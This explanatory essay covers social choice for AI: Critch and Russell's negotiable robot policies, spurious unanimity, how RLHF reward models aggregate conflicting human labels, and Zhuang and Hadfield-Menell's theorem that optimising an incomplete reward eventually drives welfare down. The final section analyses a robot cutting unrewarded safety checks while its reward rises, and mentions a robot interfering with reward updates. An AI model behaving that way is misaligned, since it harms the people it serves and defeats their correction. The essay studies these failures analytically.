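Fixed weights work if the robot applies them to whole policies before it sees the colour. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 + 27 = 54 and the even split scores 40. A robot that waits until afterwards goes wrong because it ignores the probability each owner gave that colour, which was part of the calculation that favoured the bet.

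Critch and Russell's main theorem puts them back in. A policy is efficient exactly when, for some starting weights *w*ᴬ and *w*ᴮ, the robot always picks the action that maximises

*w*ᴬ × *P*ᴬ × *E*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ × *P*ᴮ × *E*ᴮ.

*P*ᴬ is the probability Alice assigned in advance to the robot's observations so far, given its actions. *E*ᴬ is the utility she now expects from the action under her updated beliefs. Bob's terms are defined the same way. After a red cake, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, an even split scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 3. If the owners share their beliefs, *P*ᴬ and *P*ᴮ are always equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

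The proof uses an imaginary coin flip, hidden from the robot, to choose between two worlds. In one, things behave as Alice expects and only her utility counts, and in the other, the same holds for Bob. If the probabilities of the two worlds are the starting weights, a policy's expected utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob each expect from it. A robot that solves the problem treats each observation as evidence about which world it is in, so it multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two owners gave that observation, as Bayes' rule requires. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of this work, describes the coin as a fiction that ties facts to values. Alice's wishes gain weight because she was right about the cake, even though being right doesn't make her want it more.

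### Domination by the better forecaster

One red cake changes equal weights to 9 to 1. Three red cakes change them to 729 to 1, if both owners regard the colours as independent and keep their original probabilities. If the robot then divides 100 units between the owners, and each owner's score is the square root of their share, Bob gets about 0.0002 units, compared with 1.2 after one red cake.

Unequal starting weights do not prevent such swings. Even if Alice started with four times Bob's weight, the robot would give Bob the whole cake if it were green.

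How far the weights move depends on how the owners learn. Suppose both think that the baker makes only one colour. After the first red cake, Bob is certain that the next two will also be red. He initially gave a probability of 0.1 to a run of three red cakes and Alice gave it 0.9, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1. An owner loses nearly all influence only by repeatedly making worse predictions than the other or by making one very confident mistake.

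An owner's weight also depends on how well they predict what the robot will observe, which may not be the most important facts about the world. In Critch's version of the example, the owners agree that there will be a cake and disagree only about what tint the robot's sensors will give it. An owner who could tamper with the camera would have a reason to do so. The theorem does not cover tampering because it assumes the owners choose a policy and then leave the robot alone. Critch and Russell name owners who remain active as a problem for future work.

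An owner can also gain by lying about their beliefs. If Alice claims to be only 50% sure of red, a robot with equal starting weights will still give her all of a red cake, but it will cut a green one in half. Alice now expects 29 instead of 27 by her real beliefs, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18, which is less than he would expect if the robot always split the cake evenly. Critch writes that Pareto efficiency is "not an adequate solution concept on its own", and his open problems include getting owners to report honestly and making sure that both do at least as well as they would without an agreement.

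The case for a machine that settles bets is that the alternative may be worse. Critch and Russell consider two nations that could share a powerful AI system or race to build separate ones, which would leave each less time to make its own system safe. An agreement to share is easier to reach if both nations expect to do well under the system's policy. But the agreement helps only if the losing side keeps to it after the robot has settled the bet, and if the stake was control of a very powerful system, the loser may never get another chance to bargain.

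### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob expect a total of 54 from the bet, although no division of the cake is worth more than 40 in total. If the probability of red is *q*, the bet gives Alice 30*q* and Bob 30(1 − *q*) on average, so at least one of them gets an average of 15 or less. Anyone who assigns a single probability to red must therefore conclude that the bet is worse than an even split for at least one owner.

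Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) explains that it occurs when people disagree about both what they want and what they expect, and the two disagreements cancel out. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues, in which two men may both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment unanimously adopt a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it.

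The objection is that such agreement shouldn't count, because it would disappear if the parties agreed on the facts. One can reply that adults may bet their own money, which seems right for a cake, but this is much less convincing when the decision also affects people who never agreed to the bet, or when the machine has better evidence than its owners. If the robot has good evidence that both colours are equally likely, it would be carrying out a plan that, on that evidence, gives each owner an expected 15 instead of 20. Pitis makes this criticism of a related bargaining scheme and suggests working towards shared probabilities instead.

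The conflict goes beyond this example. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that if people's beliefs differ, and society must act on one set of probabilities and one utility function, the Pareto principle leads to a dictatorship. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes how to avoid this result by either relaxing the demands on society's rationality or weakening the Pareto condition. Critch and Russell's robot in effect does the first, because it treats the colour of the cake as important although neither owner does.

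Three proposals take the second way out. Each tells the machine to follow a unanimous preference only in certain cases.

| Condition | When unanimity counts | Does it count for the cake bet? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Pareto (Gilboa and colleagues, 2004) | Everyone agrees on the probabilities | No |
| Common-taste Pareto (Danan and colleagues, 2016) | Everyone ranks the relevant outcomes in the same way | No |
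| Exchange Pareto (Billot and Qu, 2021) | Everyone would still agree if they used anyone else's beliefs | No, because by Bob's beliefs Alice can expect only 3 |

Exchange Pareto still allows some bets. If cutting the cake ruined it, so that half was worth only 2, each owner would prefer the bet under either owner's beliefs, and the robot would have to respect that preference.

Under these weaker conditions, a machine that acts on a single belief can again use fixed weights, taking a weighted average of people's beliefs as its own. With equal weights on the owners' utilities, the robot halves the cake, because the bet is worth 30 in total whatever the average belief is. But if Alice's weight were above two thirds, the robot would still give her the whole cake.

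Even restricted Pareto can be too strong when people have different information. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses this problem, which Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato named complementary ignorance. Suppose three horses race, and Alice learns that horse 1 lost while Bob learns that horse 2 lost. Each now thinks there is a one-half chance that horse 3 won, so both are indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet against it. A machine that respects their agreement will be indifferent too, although their combined information shows that horse 3 won.

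Even people with the same beliefs can agree spuriously if those beliefs are vague. In an example by Kurata and Nakamura, a reform would give the politician Ann 30 and her colleague Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in another. The status quo gives both 0. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for the first state. Neither would call the status quo at least as good as the reform, because Ann expects to gain from the reform if the probability is 80%, and Bob does if it is 20%. A machine that respected this shared doubt could not call the status quo at least as good either, although the reform lowers their combined payoff by 40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that respecting such doubts in general gives one person's tastes all the weight, unless everyone whose tastes count holds the same precise belief.

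Their follow-up, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), finds no such dictatorship when people agree on the probabilities and are unsure only about their own tastes. This suggests that uncertainty about the facts causes the dictatorship, and that respecting people's doubts is otherwise harmless.

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, drops the Pareto condition and instead has society defer to each person about gambles that change only that person's prospects. Differing beliefs can still cause conflict. In one of Mori's examples, the first person believes one option raises their own chance of a good outcome from a quarter to three quarters and leaves the second person's chance at a half. The second person believes the same about the other option, with the roles reversed. Each thinks the choice affects nobody else,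 so each claims the right to make it. Mori therefore limits the deference to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The rule still doesn't settle how to divide the cake if the robot has to hand out all of it, because changing Alice's share also changes Bob's.

### Owners who differ in patience

Weights can also drift when everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose Alice values a benefit tomorrow at 0.9 times the same benefit today, and Bob values it at 0.5 times (their discount factors). Tomorrow the robot will have time for either an errand worth 6 to Alice or one worth 10 to Bob. With equal weights today, Alice's errand scores 5.4 and Bob's scores 5, so the robot plans to run hers. If it resets to equal weights tomorrow, the scores will be 6 and 10, and it will run his instead.

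Pitis proves that no fixed weighting can avoid such reversals in general. Because Alice and Bob both have some weight, the robot's discount factor would have to equal both her 0.9 and his 0.5, which is impossible. To stay consistent, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor after every step. Tomorrow's weights are then 0.9 and 0.5, the scores are again 5.4 and 5, and Alice gets her errand as planned. But the reward for running Bob's errand now depends on how long the robot has been working, so a reward based only on the present situation is not enough.

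In Pitis's own example, the reversals leave an agent with the worst of three options. The agent adds the value of work, which has a discount factor of 0.9, to the value of play, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Playing forever is worth 1, working forever is worth 3, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever.

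The consistent rule lets the more patient party dominate. Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows by a factor of 1.8 every day, and after ten days it is about 357 times his, even though neither has made a mistake. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which moves each weight part of the way back to its starting value at every step. If the robot scales the weights so that Alice's stays at 1 and moves them a tenth of the way back each day, Bob's weight settles at 0.2 instead of shrinking towards zero. The robot will then sometimes abandon its earlier plans. Pitis accepts this because he does not think people should be stuck with the preferences of their ancestors.

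## A language model trained on pooled human preferences

The household robot started with a utility function for each owner, but chatbot developers usually have much less information about people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices, called labels, to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number. They then train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

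Developers can train a language model on pooled human preferences without anyone deciding how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers chose one.

### One reward for many people

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers *a* and *b* have rewards *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), it predicts that a person will pick *a* with probability

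e^(*r*(*a*)) / (e^(*r*(*a*)) + e^(*r*(*b*))).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded labels as likely as possible.

This makes sense for one person who sometimes makes mistakes, or for many people with the same tastes. When tastes differ, the rewards don't represent any particular person's preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe them as the utilities of a "mythical" user whose choices would best match everyone's pooled labels.

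Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. A is better by 1 unit of utility for 51 of them and worse by 10 for the other 49, so B's total utility is higher by 490 − 51 = 439. But if everyone labels according to their preference, A wins 51% of the comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. Without a penalty for drift, the trained chatbot always gives A. With a penalty, a chatbot that originally gave both answers equally often would give A 60% of the time at a penalty strength of 0.1, and 98% at 0.01.

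The labels would be the same if the 51 gained 10 and the 49 lost 1, but then A would be the better choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose annotators are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

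Real people hesitate over close choices, and their hesitation gives some information about how strongly they prefer an option. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the 51 pick A only 73% of the time, while the 49 almost never do. A then wins about 37% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher. But choices barely distinguish large losses from even larger ones, because a person who loses 10 units already picks B nearly every time, and one who loses 1,000 cannot pick it much more often. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), an option that gives 70% of people 1 unit wins at least 51% of the comparisons, however much the other 30% lose.

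The same limit makes it hard to be a utility monster. In the ten-party example, maximizing the sum gave 99.91 of the 100 units to the party that gained most from each unit. Suppose the parties instead label whether they prefer a proposal or an equal split. If they always choose the option they prefer, any proposal to take from the other nine and give to that party loses by nine labels to one. If they sometimes choose the option they like less, as the formula predicts, that party can win narrowly, but only with proposals that take less than about 1.4 units from each of the others. It would do better by submitting more labels than the others, because every label counts equally.

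### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the rewards follow a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, the equivalent is an answer's win rate, averaged over all the answers it could face. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rewards rank answers in exactly this order when the data are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to come up, and the reward model can give any answer any reward. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins, so an answer that wins more must have a higher reward.

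Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A. This is good for the minority, who rank A last, and the majority still get their second choice. But B wins only because the developers included C, which nobody ranks first, in the comparisons. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40.

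The majority can also get A by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, the average win rates become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way.

The Borda ranking does match average utility when people's differences from the average behave like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every answer, because under mild further conditions the errors cancel. The Pell Grant example is far from this case, because opinions about the grants vary much more than opinions about most other advice.

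### A lower reward for a better answer

The Borda count respects unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer wins their direct comparison and does at least as well against every other answer. But real reward models calculate rewards from an answer's features, so they cannot assign an arbitrary reward to every answer. Under this restriction, the resulting rewards can violate even Pareto efficiency.

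*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each annotator ranks answers by their own weights, and the developer looks for the one set of weights that best predicts everyone's labels. To see what can go wrong, suppose the features are helpfulness and harmlessness, and the training data contain only the first three answers in this table. Two thirds of the annotators look only at helpfulness, and the other third look only at harmlessness.

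| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 6 | 0.47 |
| R | 5 | 3 | 0.94 |
| S (not in the training data) | 6 | 9 | −2.34 |

The majority prefer R to Q and Q to P. Among these three answers, every gain in helpfulness comes with a larger loss of harmlessness, so a lower total of the two scores predicts the majority's choices. The best-fitting weight for each score is −0.47. The reward model therefore ranks S last, although S is more helpful and more harmless than the others and every annotator would prefer it.

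Including unanimous comparisons in the training data would help prevent this for an answer as different from P as S is, but not for one nearly identical to P. Suppose the developer adds an answer that scores 2.01 and 8.01, and every annotator prefers it to P. The best-fitting reward model still ranks it below P. The formula gives each of two such similar answers almost a 50% chance of being preferred, so getting their order wrong hardly worsens the fit. Correcting the order would require different weights, which would fit the contested comparisons worse.

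Ge and colleagues prove that this problem affects a wide range of training methods that add up a penalty for every label the rewards contradict. If the penalty is convex and grows with the size of the error, as in the Bradley-Terry case, there are sets of answers and annotators for which the method reverses a unanimous preference. The method can also contradict the majority on a pair even when some set of weights would match the majority on every pair. Counting only the majority's choice on each pair solves the second problem, but no such rule always follows unanimous preferences in the linear model.

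Their remedy is a voting rule with the unwieldy name of leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

1. Give each answer one point for every other answer that it beats by a majority.
2. Discard every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference or that no set of feature weights could produce.
3. Among the remaining rankings, put the answer with the most points first if any of them allows it, and otherwise the next best. Fill the other places in the same way.

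At least one ranking always remains after the second step, because each annotator's own ranking respects all unanimous preferences. The rule runs in a reasonable time and needs to know only which answer the majority prefers in each pair and which pairs are unanimous. But it always puts an answer first if more than half of the annotators do, so it would choose A in the example of the 51 and the 49. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical result and do not claim that it outperforms existing training methods.

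A guarantee about unanimity also rarely applies when there are thousands of annotators, because they will rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, think it matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer that is worse than another by every principle should not get a higher reward. Some developers already train on comparisons made according to such principles.

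Hollender and Kraiczy first tested whether a more flexible reward model would solve the problem. It does not, at least for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree or the outputs of a small neural network with one hidden layer and a suitable limit on its parameters. Three voters and two features are enough for a failure. Their construction uses more answers as the degree of the polynomial rises, from four for a linear reward to eight for degree two and 112 for degree ten. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots, can fail in the same way.

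Changing the data works better. They prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even between answers outside the training data, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. A comparison's direction is the mix of features by which the two answers differ, and its length is the size of the difference. Under these conditions, how well the reward fits one voter's labels depends only on the overall size of its weights and on the angle between them and the voter's weights. If the reward's weights opposed a change that every voter wanted, turning them towards that change would improve the fit for every voter, so they could not have been the best fit.

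The comparisons between P, Q and R are far from this ideal because helpfulness rises as harmlessness falls in each. A developer could add pairs of answers that differ only in helpfulness or only in harmlessness. Rescaling can make the lengths equal, but covering all directions evenly may require new data. A real reward model also has far more than two features.

### Other rules for combining labels

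Respecting unanimity would not help the 49 people who lose 10 units from answer A, because the other 51 want A. The table compares how often different rules would give A if everyone labeled according to their preference and there were no penalty for drift.

| Rule | Aim | How often it gives A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Highest average win rate | 100% |
| Nash learning | Win at least half of the comparisons with any other policy | 100% |
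| Sign estimator | Agree with as many labels as possible | 100% |
| Maximin, if each group's worse answer is worth 0 | Highest expected utility for the worse-off group | 91% |
| Exact proportionality | Give each answer as often as people rank it first | 51% |
| Sum of utilities | Highest total utility | 0% |

Gölz and colleagues compare methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. If each person's worse answer is worth 0, A has an average utility of 0.51 and B has 4.9, so choosing A gives a ratio of 9.6.

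For their general results, they put all utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick what they prefer. If each person labels one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 when β is 10. To see why, suppose 9% of people get 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other, while the remaining 91% get 0.02 from every answer except the special one. The special answer then has about five times the average utility of any other. But the 9% choose it almost every time and the rest are nearly indifferent, so every comparison is close to a tie and the pooled labels cannot identify it.

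Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. It looks for a policy, possibly a randomized one, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy the chatbot could adopt. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee. At β = 10, its distortion is more than 5 but at most 25 if the chatbot may drift freely from its original behaviour. If the drift is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

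Training on pooled preferences can favour an answer that nearly everyone likes less if annotators mostly compare answers with ones the chatbot will not give. Suppose nearly all comparisons set answer *a* or *b* against a very popular answer *c*. A tiny minority love *b*, so *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does and gets a higher reward than *a*, although nearly everyone prefers *a* to *b*. If the chatbot almost never gave *c* originally and must stay close to its old behaviour, it has to choose between *a* and *b*, and it chooses *b*. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the policies that are available.

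A low distortion still doesn't protect any particular minority, because a policy can have a high average utility while some people do very badly.

The sign estimator also targets average utility. It replaces the Bradley-Terry penalty with a count of the labels that contradict the rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it ranks answers by average utility if tastes are symmetric. Tastes are symmetric when, for every group that likes something more than average, an equally large group likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. The standard method can go wrong even when tastes are symmetric. When the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, it weights each person's utilities by how variable their choices are, so people who are sure of what they want count less.

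In a simulation with artificial personas based on real users, the sign estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. The angle between the learned weights and the population's average weights was 41 degrees, compared with 63 for standard RLHF. The researchers did not make the personas' tastes symmetric, so the method can help even when its main assumption fails. But it does not help a minority with unusually strong preferences. In the example of the 70% and the 30%, it follows the majority, as standard RLHF does.

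Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give minorities a share of the answers instead. A chatbot could pick a person at random and give that person's favourite answer, a rule known as random dictatorship. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove in a linear model that nobody can gain by lying under this rule. However, pooled comparisons do not always show how many people rank each answer first, so Kim and colleagues work out which shares are possible. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every other answer, so the share of people who rank it first cannot exceed its lowest win rate. In the Borda example, the lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. The shares must add up to 100%, so 60% of people rank A first and 40% rank B first.

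Kim and colleagues' method gives each group's favourite answer a probability of at least some fraction of the group's share. It also respects unanimous preferences and limits how much a group can gain by lying. It does this without labels of who belongs to which group. One setting moves the policy towards an answer that beats every other by a majority, if there is one, but makes the policy less proportional. Kim and colleagues tested the method on recommendations and on language models.

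Exact proportionality would roughly halve the expected loss in the 51/49 example, from 439 units to 224. But it counts only first choices, so it would ignore a compromise that everyone ranks second. It is also risky when some requests are dangerous. If 2% of people most wanted instructions for a crime, the chatbot would give them 2% of the time.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies maximin to groups of annotators, training the chatbot for the group it currently satisfies least. In a small experiment, the majority wanted positive sentences and the minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote short, positive sentences. This shows that the method can satisfy both groups when their preferences are compatible, but the experiment did not test what happens when one group must lose.

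In the example of the 51 and the 49, maximin's choice depends on where each group's utility scale starts. If each group's worse answer is worth 0 and the chatbot may randomise, maximin gives A 91% of the time, because the 51 gain so little from A that they need it often to match the 49's expected utility. If B is worth 0 to everyone, maximin always gives B, since A would put the 49 at −10. Maximin also needs a separate reward for each group, so the developer has to know or estimate which group each label came from.

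Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximise total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose compared with a random choice between the two answers. Suppose one person gains 1,000 units from an answer and 99 others lose 5 each. Maximising total welfare without a limit would mean always giving that answer, which leaves each of the 99 people 2.5 units worse off, on average, than a random choice would. With a limit of 1 unit, that answer can be given at most 70% of the time. This reduces total welfare but prevents one person's gain from completely determining which answer is given.

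Someone still has to set the limit, and the developer needs to know how strongly each person feels. The developer can learn this by asking each person for many labels, because people hesitate less when they care more. But this works only if people who care equally also hesitate equally. Otherwise, a more decisive person would seem to have more at stake.

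## A reward that leaves out something people care about

A limit on how much anyone may lose protects people only from losses that the system measures. No other rule for combining objectives can protect an objective that is missing from the reward, either.

Suppose a household robot divides 100 units of effort among cooking, cleaning and safety checks. Its owners' welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on a task helps less than the one before, and welfare falls without limit as the effort on any task approaches zero. The designer forgot the safety checks, so the reward adds up only the logarithms for cooking and cleaning. The table shows what happens as the robot gets better at earning reward.

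| Cooking, cleaning, safety checks | Reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 60 | 5.99 | 10.09 |
| 33.3 each | 7.01 | 10.52 |
| 45, 45, 10 | 7.61 | 9.92 |
| 49.5, 49.5, 1 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| 49.95, 49.95, 0.1 | 7.82 | 5.52 |
| 49.9995, 49.9995, 0.001 | 7.82 | 0.92 |

The owners benefit at first because the robot was spending too much effort on safety checks. Welfare peaks at the even split and then declines. The reward is highest at 50, 50 and 0, but welfare falls without limit as the effort on safety checks approaches zero. Cutting the checks from 1 unit to 0.001 raises the reward by only 0.02 and lowers welfare by 6.9.

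Pareto efficiency on the two listed tasks requires the robot to put no effort into safety checks, since that effort could go to cooking or cleaning instead. Changing the weights doesn't help. If cooking counts double, the robot spends 66.7 units on cooking, 33.3 on cleaning and still nothing on safety. Even a test for efficiency on all three tasks would find nothing wrong, because the robot cannot resume the checks without doing less cooking or cleaning.

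*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward designers to people who draft contracts, who also have to turn what they want into terms that somebody can apply. Designers leave out some things people value by mistake, and others because they are hard to measure or would cost too much to include.

### When an incomplete reward must do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete reward is certain to end this badly. In its model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for shared resources, and each has a minimum value. The reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises whenever one of those does. The robot gradually moves the world from one possible state to another, and its reward approaches the highest possible value,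 or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

The first result is that if the robot settles in one state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. This may be fairly harmless. For example, if the robot had to spend at least 20 units on safety checks, it would spend 20 on them and 40 on each of the two listed attributes. Welfare would then be 10.37, close to the best possible 10.52.

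The main theorem shows that welfare eventually falls below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, for any level of welfare, the possible states with at least that much welfare must form a compact set, which means that the set includes its boundary and that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit within it. Second, at least one unlisted attribute must have a low enough minimum.

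To apply this to the household robot, we can treat the logarithm of each amount of effort as an attribute, since it has no lower limit as the effort approaches zero. The proof for a welfare level of 5 goes as follows:

1. Among all divisions with a welfare of at least 5, one has the highest reward. (Such a division must exist because the set is compact.) It leaves 0.059 units for safety checks and has a reward of 7.8229.
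2. From there, the robot can still move a little effort from safety checks to cooking, which raises the reward.
3. The highest possible reward, 7.8240, is therefore out of reach of every division with a welfare of at least 5.
4. As the robot's reward approaches 7.8240, it passes 7.8229. From then on, welfare must be below 5.

The same argument works for a welfare level of −5 or −500, as long as the minimum for safety checks is low enough to permit the second step.

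The result depends largely on the compactness condition. If welfare were the total number of units, the division of 50, 50 and 0 would give a welfare of 100, the same as any other full division, so leaving out the safety checks would not reduce welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if the welfare gained per unit of resources, which they call an attribute's sensitivity, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by the effort already spent, so a task that gets 10 units has a sensitivity of 0.1.

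They also prove a converse. If the set is not compact for some level of welfare, a robot can push at least one incomplete reward to its highest value while welfare keeps returning to that level. Harm is then still possible, but it is no longer certain for every incomplete reward.

The result also depends on competition for resources. If safety checks ran on a separate battery that couldn't power cooking or cleaning, the robot would gain nothing by cutting them. The result also requires the robot to keep optimising, because a robot that stopped at the even split would have served its owners perfectly despite its incomplete reward.

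A NeurIPS peer reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised the theorem roughly as saying that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. This summary makes the theorem sound more obvious than it is, because the agent must also have a reason to enter that region. The meta-review raises the more practical concern of how far the result applies to current systems.

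Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. People care about the sum of its scores for advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of those scores can add up to at most 100. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, their simulation shows the sum rising at first and then dropping below where it started. The same happens with every other pair. The harm is limited here because negative scores also count toward the 100 when squared. The system therefore leaves the unrewarded scores at zero, and the sum ends at 14.1, compared with a possible 20.

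### Holding things fixed and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies. Suppose the household robot starts with 10 units allocated to cooking, 30 to cleaning and 60 to safety checks, which gives a welfare of 9.80.

The first remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything the reward leaves out. It would then keep spending 60 units on safety checks and divide the other 40 evenly, which would raise welfare to 10.09. Any gain in reward would also be a gain in welfare. This is difficult because the robot has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate it by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do reliably.

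The second remedy is to let people replace the reward at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot could give up a great deal of safety for a tiny improvement in cooking before anyone reacted. Only switching it off immediately is certain to avoid a loss. The analysis therefore assumes that the robot wastes nothing and cuts unlisted attributes only to improve listed ones. If people then list the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small increases in reward also increase welfare. In the example, they would start with cooking and cleaning, then change the list once safety checks became scarce. They must update the list in time, and the robot must neither move too fast nor interfere with the update.

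Combining the two ideas gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, people list the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds everything else fixed. It would first even out cooking and safety checks at 35 each, leaving cleaning at 30, and then move some of the surplus to cleaning. Repeating this leads to the best possible state, which here is the even split. But the robot must be able to hold unlisted things fixed, and people must know how much each attribute currently matters. So somebody must eventually remember the safety checks, even if the first reward left them out.

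### More objectives, diminishing returns and targets

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert suggest scoring a system from the start on a longer list of objectives, including happiness, autonomy, fairness, diversity, predictability and whether people can interrupt it, so that the objectives limit one another. They worry that any single goal concrete enough to act on will miss something important. They would combine the scores with a formula that penalises losses more than it rewards gains, such as soft maximin.

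Adding tasks to the household robot's reward helps only if the safety checks are among them. With all three tasks in the reward, the robot chooses the even split. But if the owners also care about a fourth task that the reward omits, that task gets nothing, and welfare again falls without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies whether a reward omits one attribute or ninety-nine, so although adding objectives makes an omission less likely, any that remain are no less harmful.

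Vamplew and colleagues say the list of objectives must include every aspect of the problem that any affected person considers relevant. They acknowledge that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most research considers two to four. A system based on one psychological theory of basic human values would need ten objectives.

In one design they describe, the agent learns a set of efficient policies in advance and watches how the user reacts to its actions. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of what the user wants and switches to another policy in the set. This could correct a poor balance between cooking and cleaning, but it could not restore the safety checks, because every policy that is efficient on the two listed tasks omits them.

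Diminishing returns do not help with an omission either. The robot's reward already uses logarithms, which is why the robot divides its effort evenly between cooking and cleaning. The logarithms keep it from neglecting one listed task for the other, but they give it no reason to spend effort on anything else.

Target levels are more promising. In biology, homeostasis keeps a quantity such as body temperature within a healthy range, since too much is as harmful as too little. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, recommend targets for needs that have a natural limit, and rewards with diminishing returns for open-ended goals. Targets violate an assumption of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because the reward no longer rises whenever a listed attribute does.

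Suppose the robot gets its highest reward when it spends exactly 30 units each on cooking and cleaning. It then has no use for the other 40 units. If the owners can use them for safety checks, welfare is 10.49, almost the best possible. Otherwise the units may stay idle, and the house is as unsafe as before. A target therefore helps most to protect things that already exist and that the robot might otherwise use up, such as a forest or someone's savings. The targets must also be low enough to leave some units over. With targets of 50 units each, the robot again spends 50 on cooking, 50 on cleaning and nothing on safety checks.

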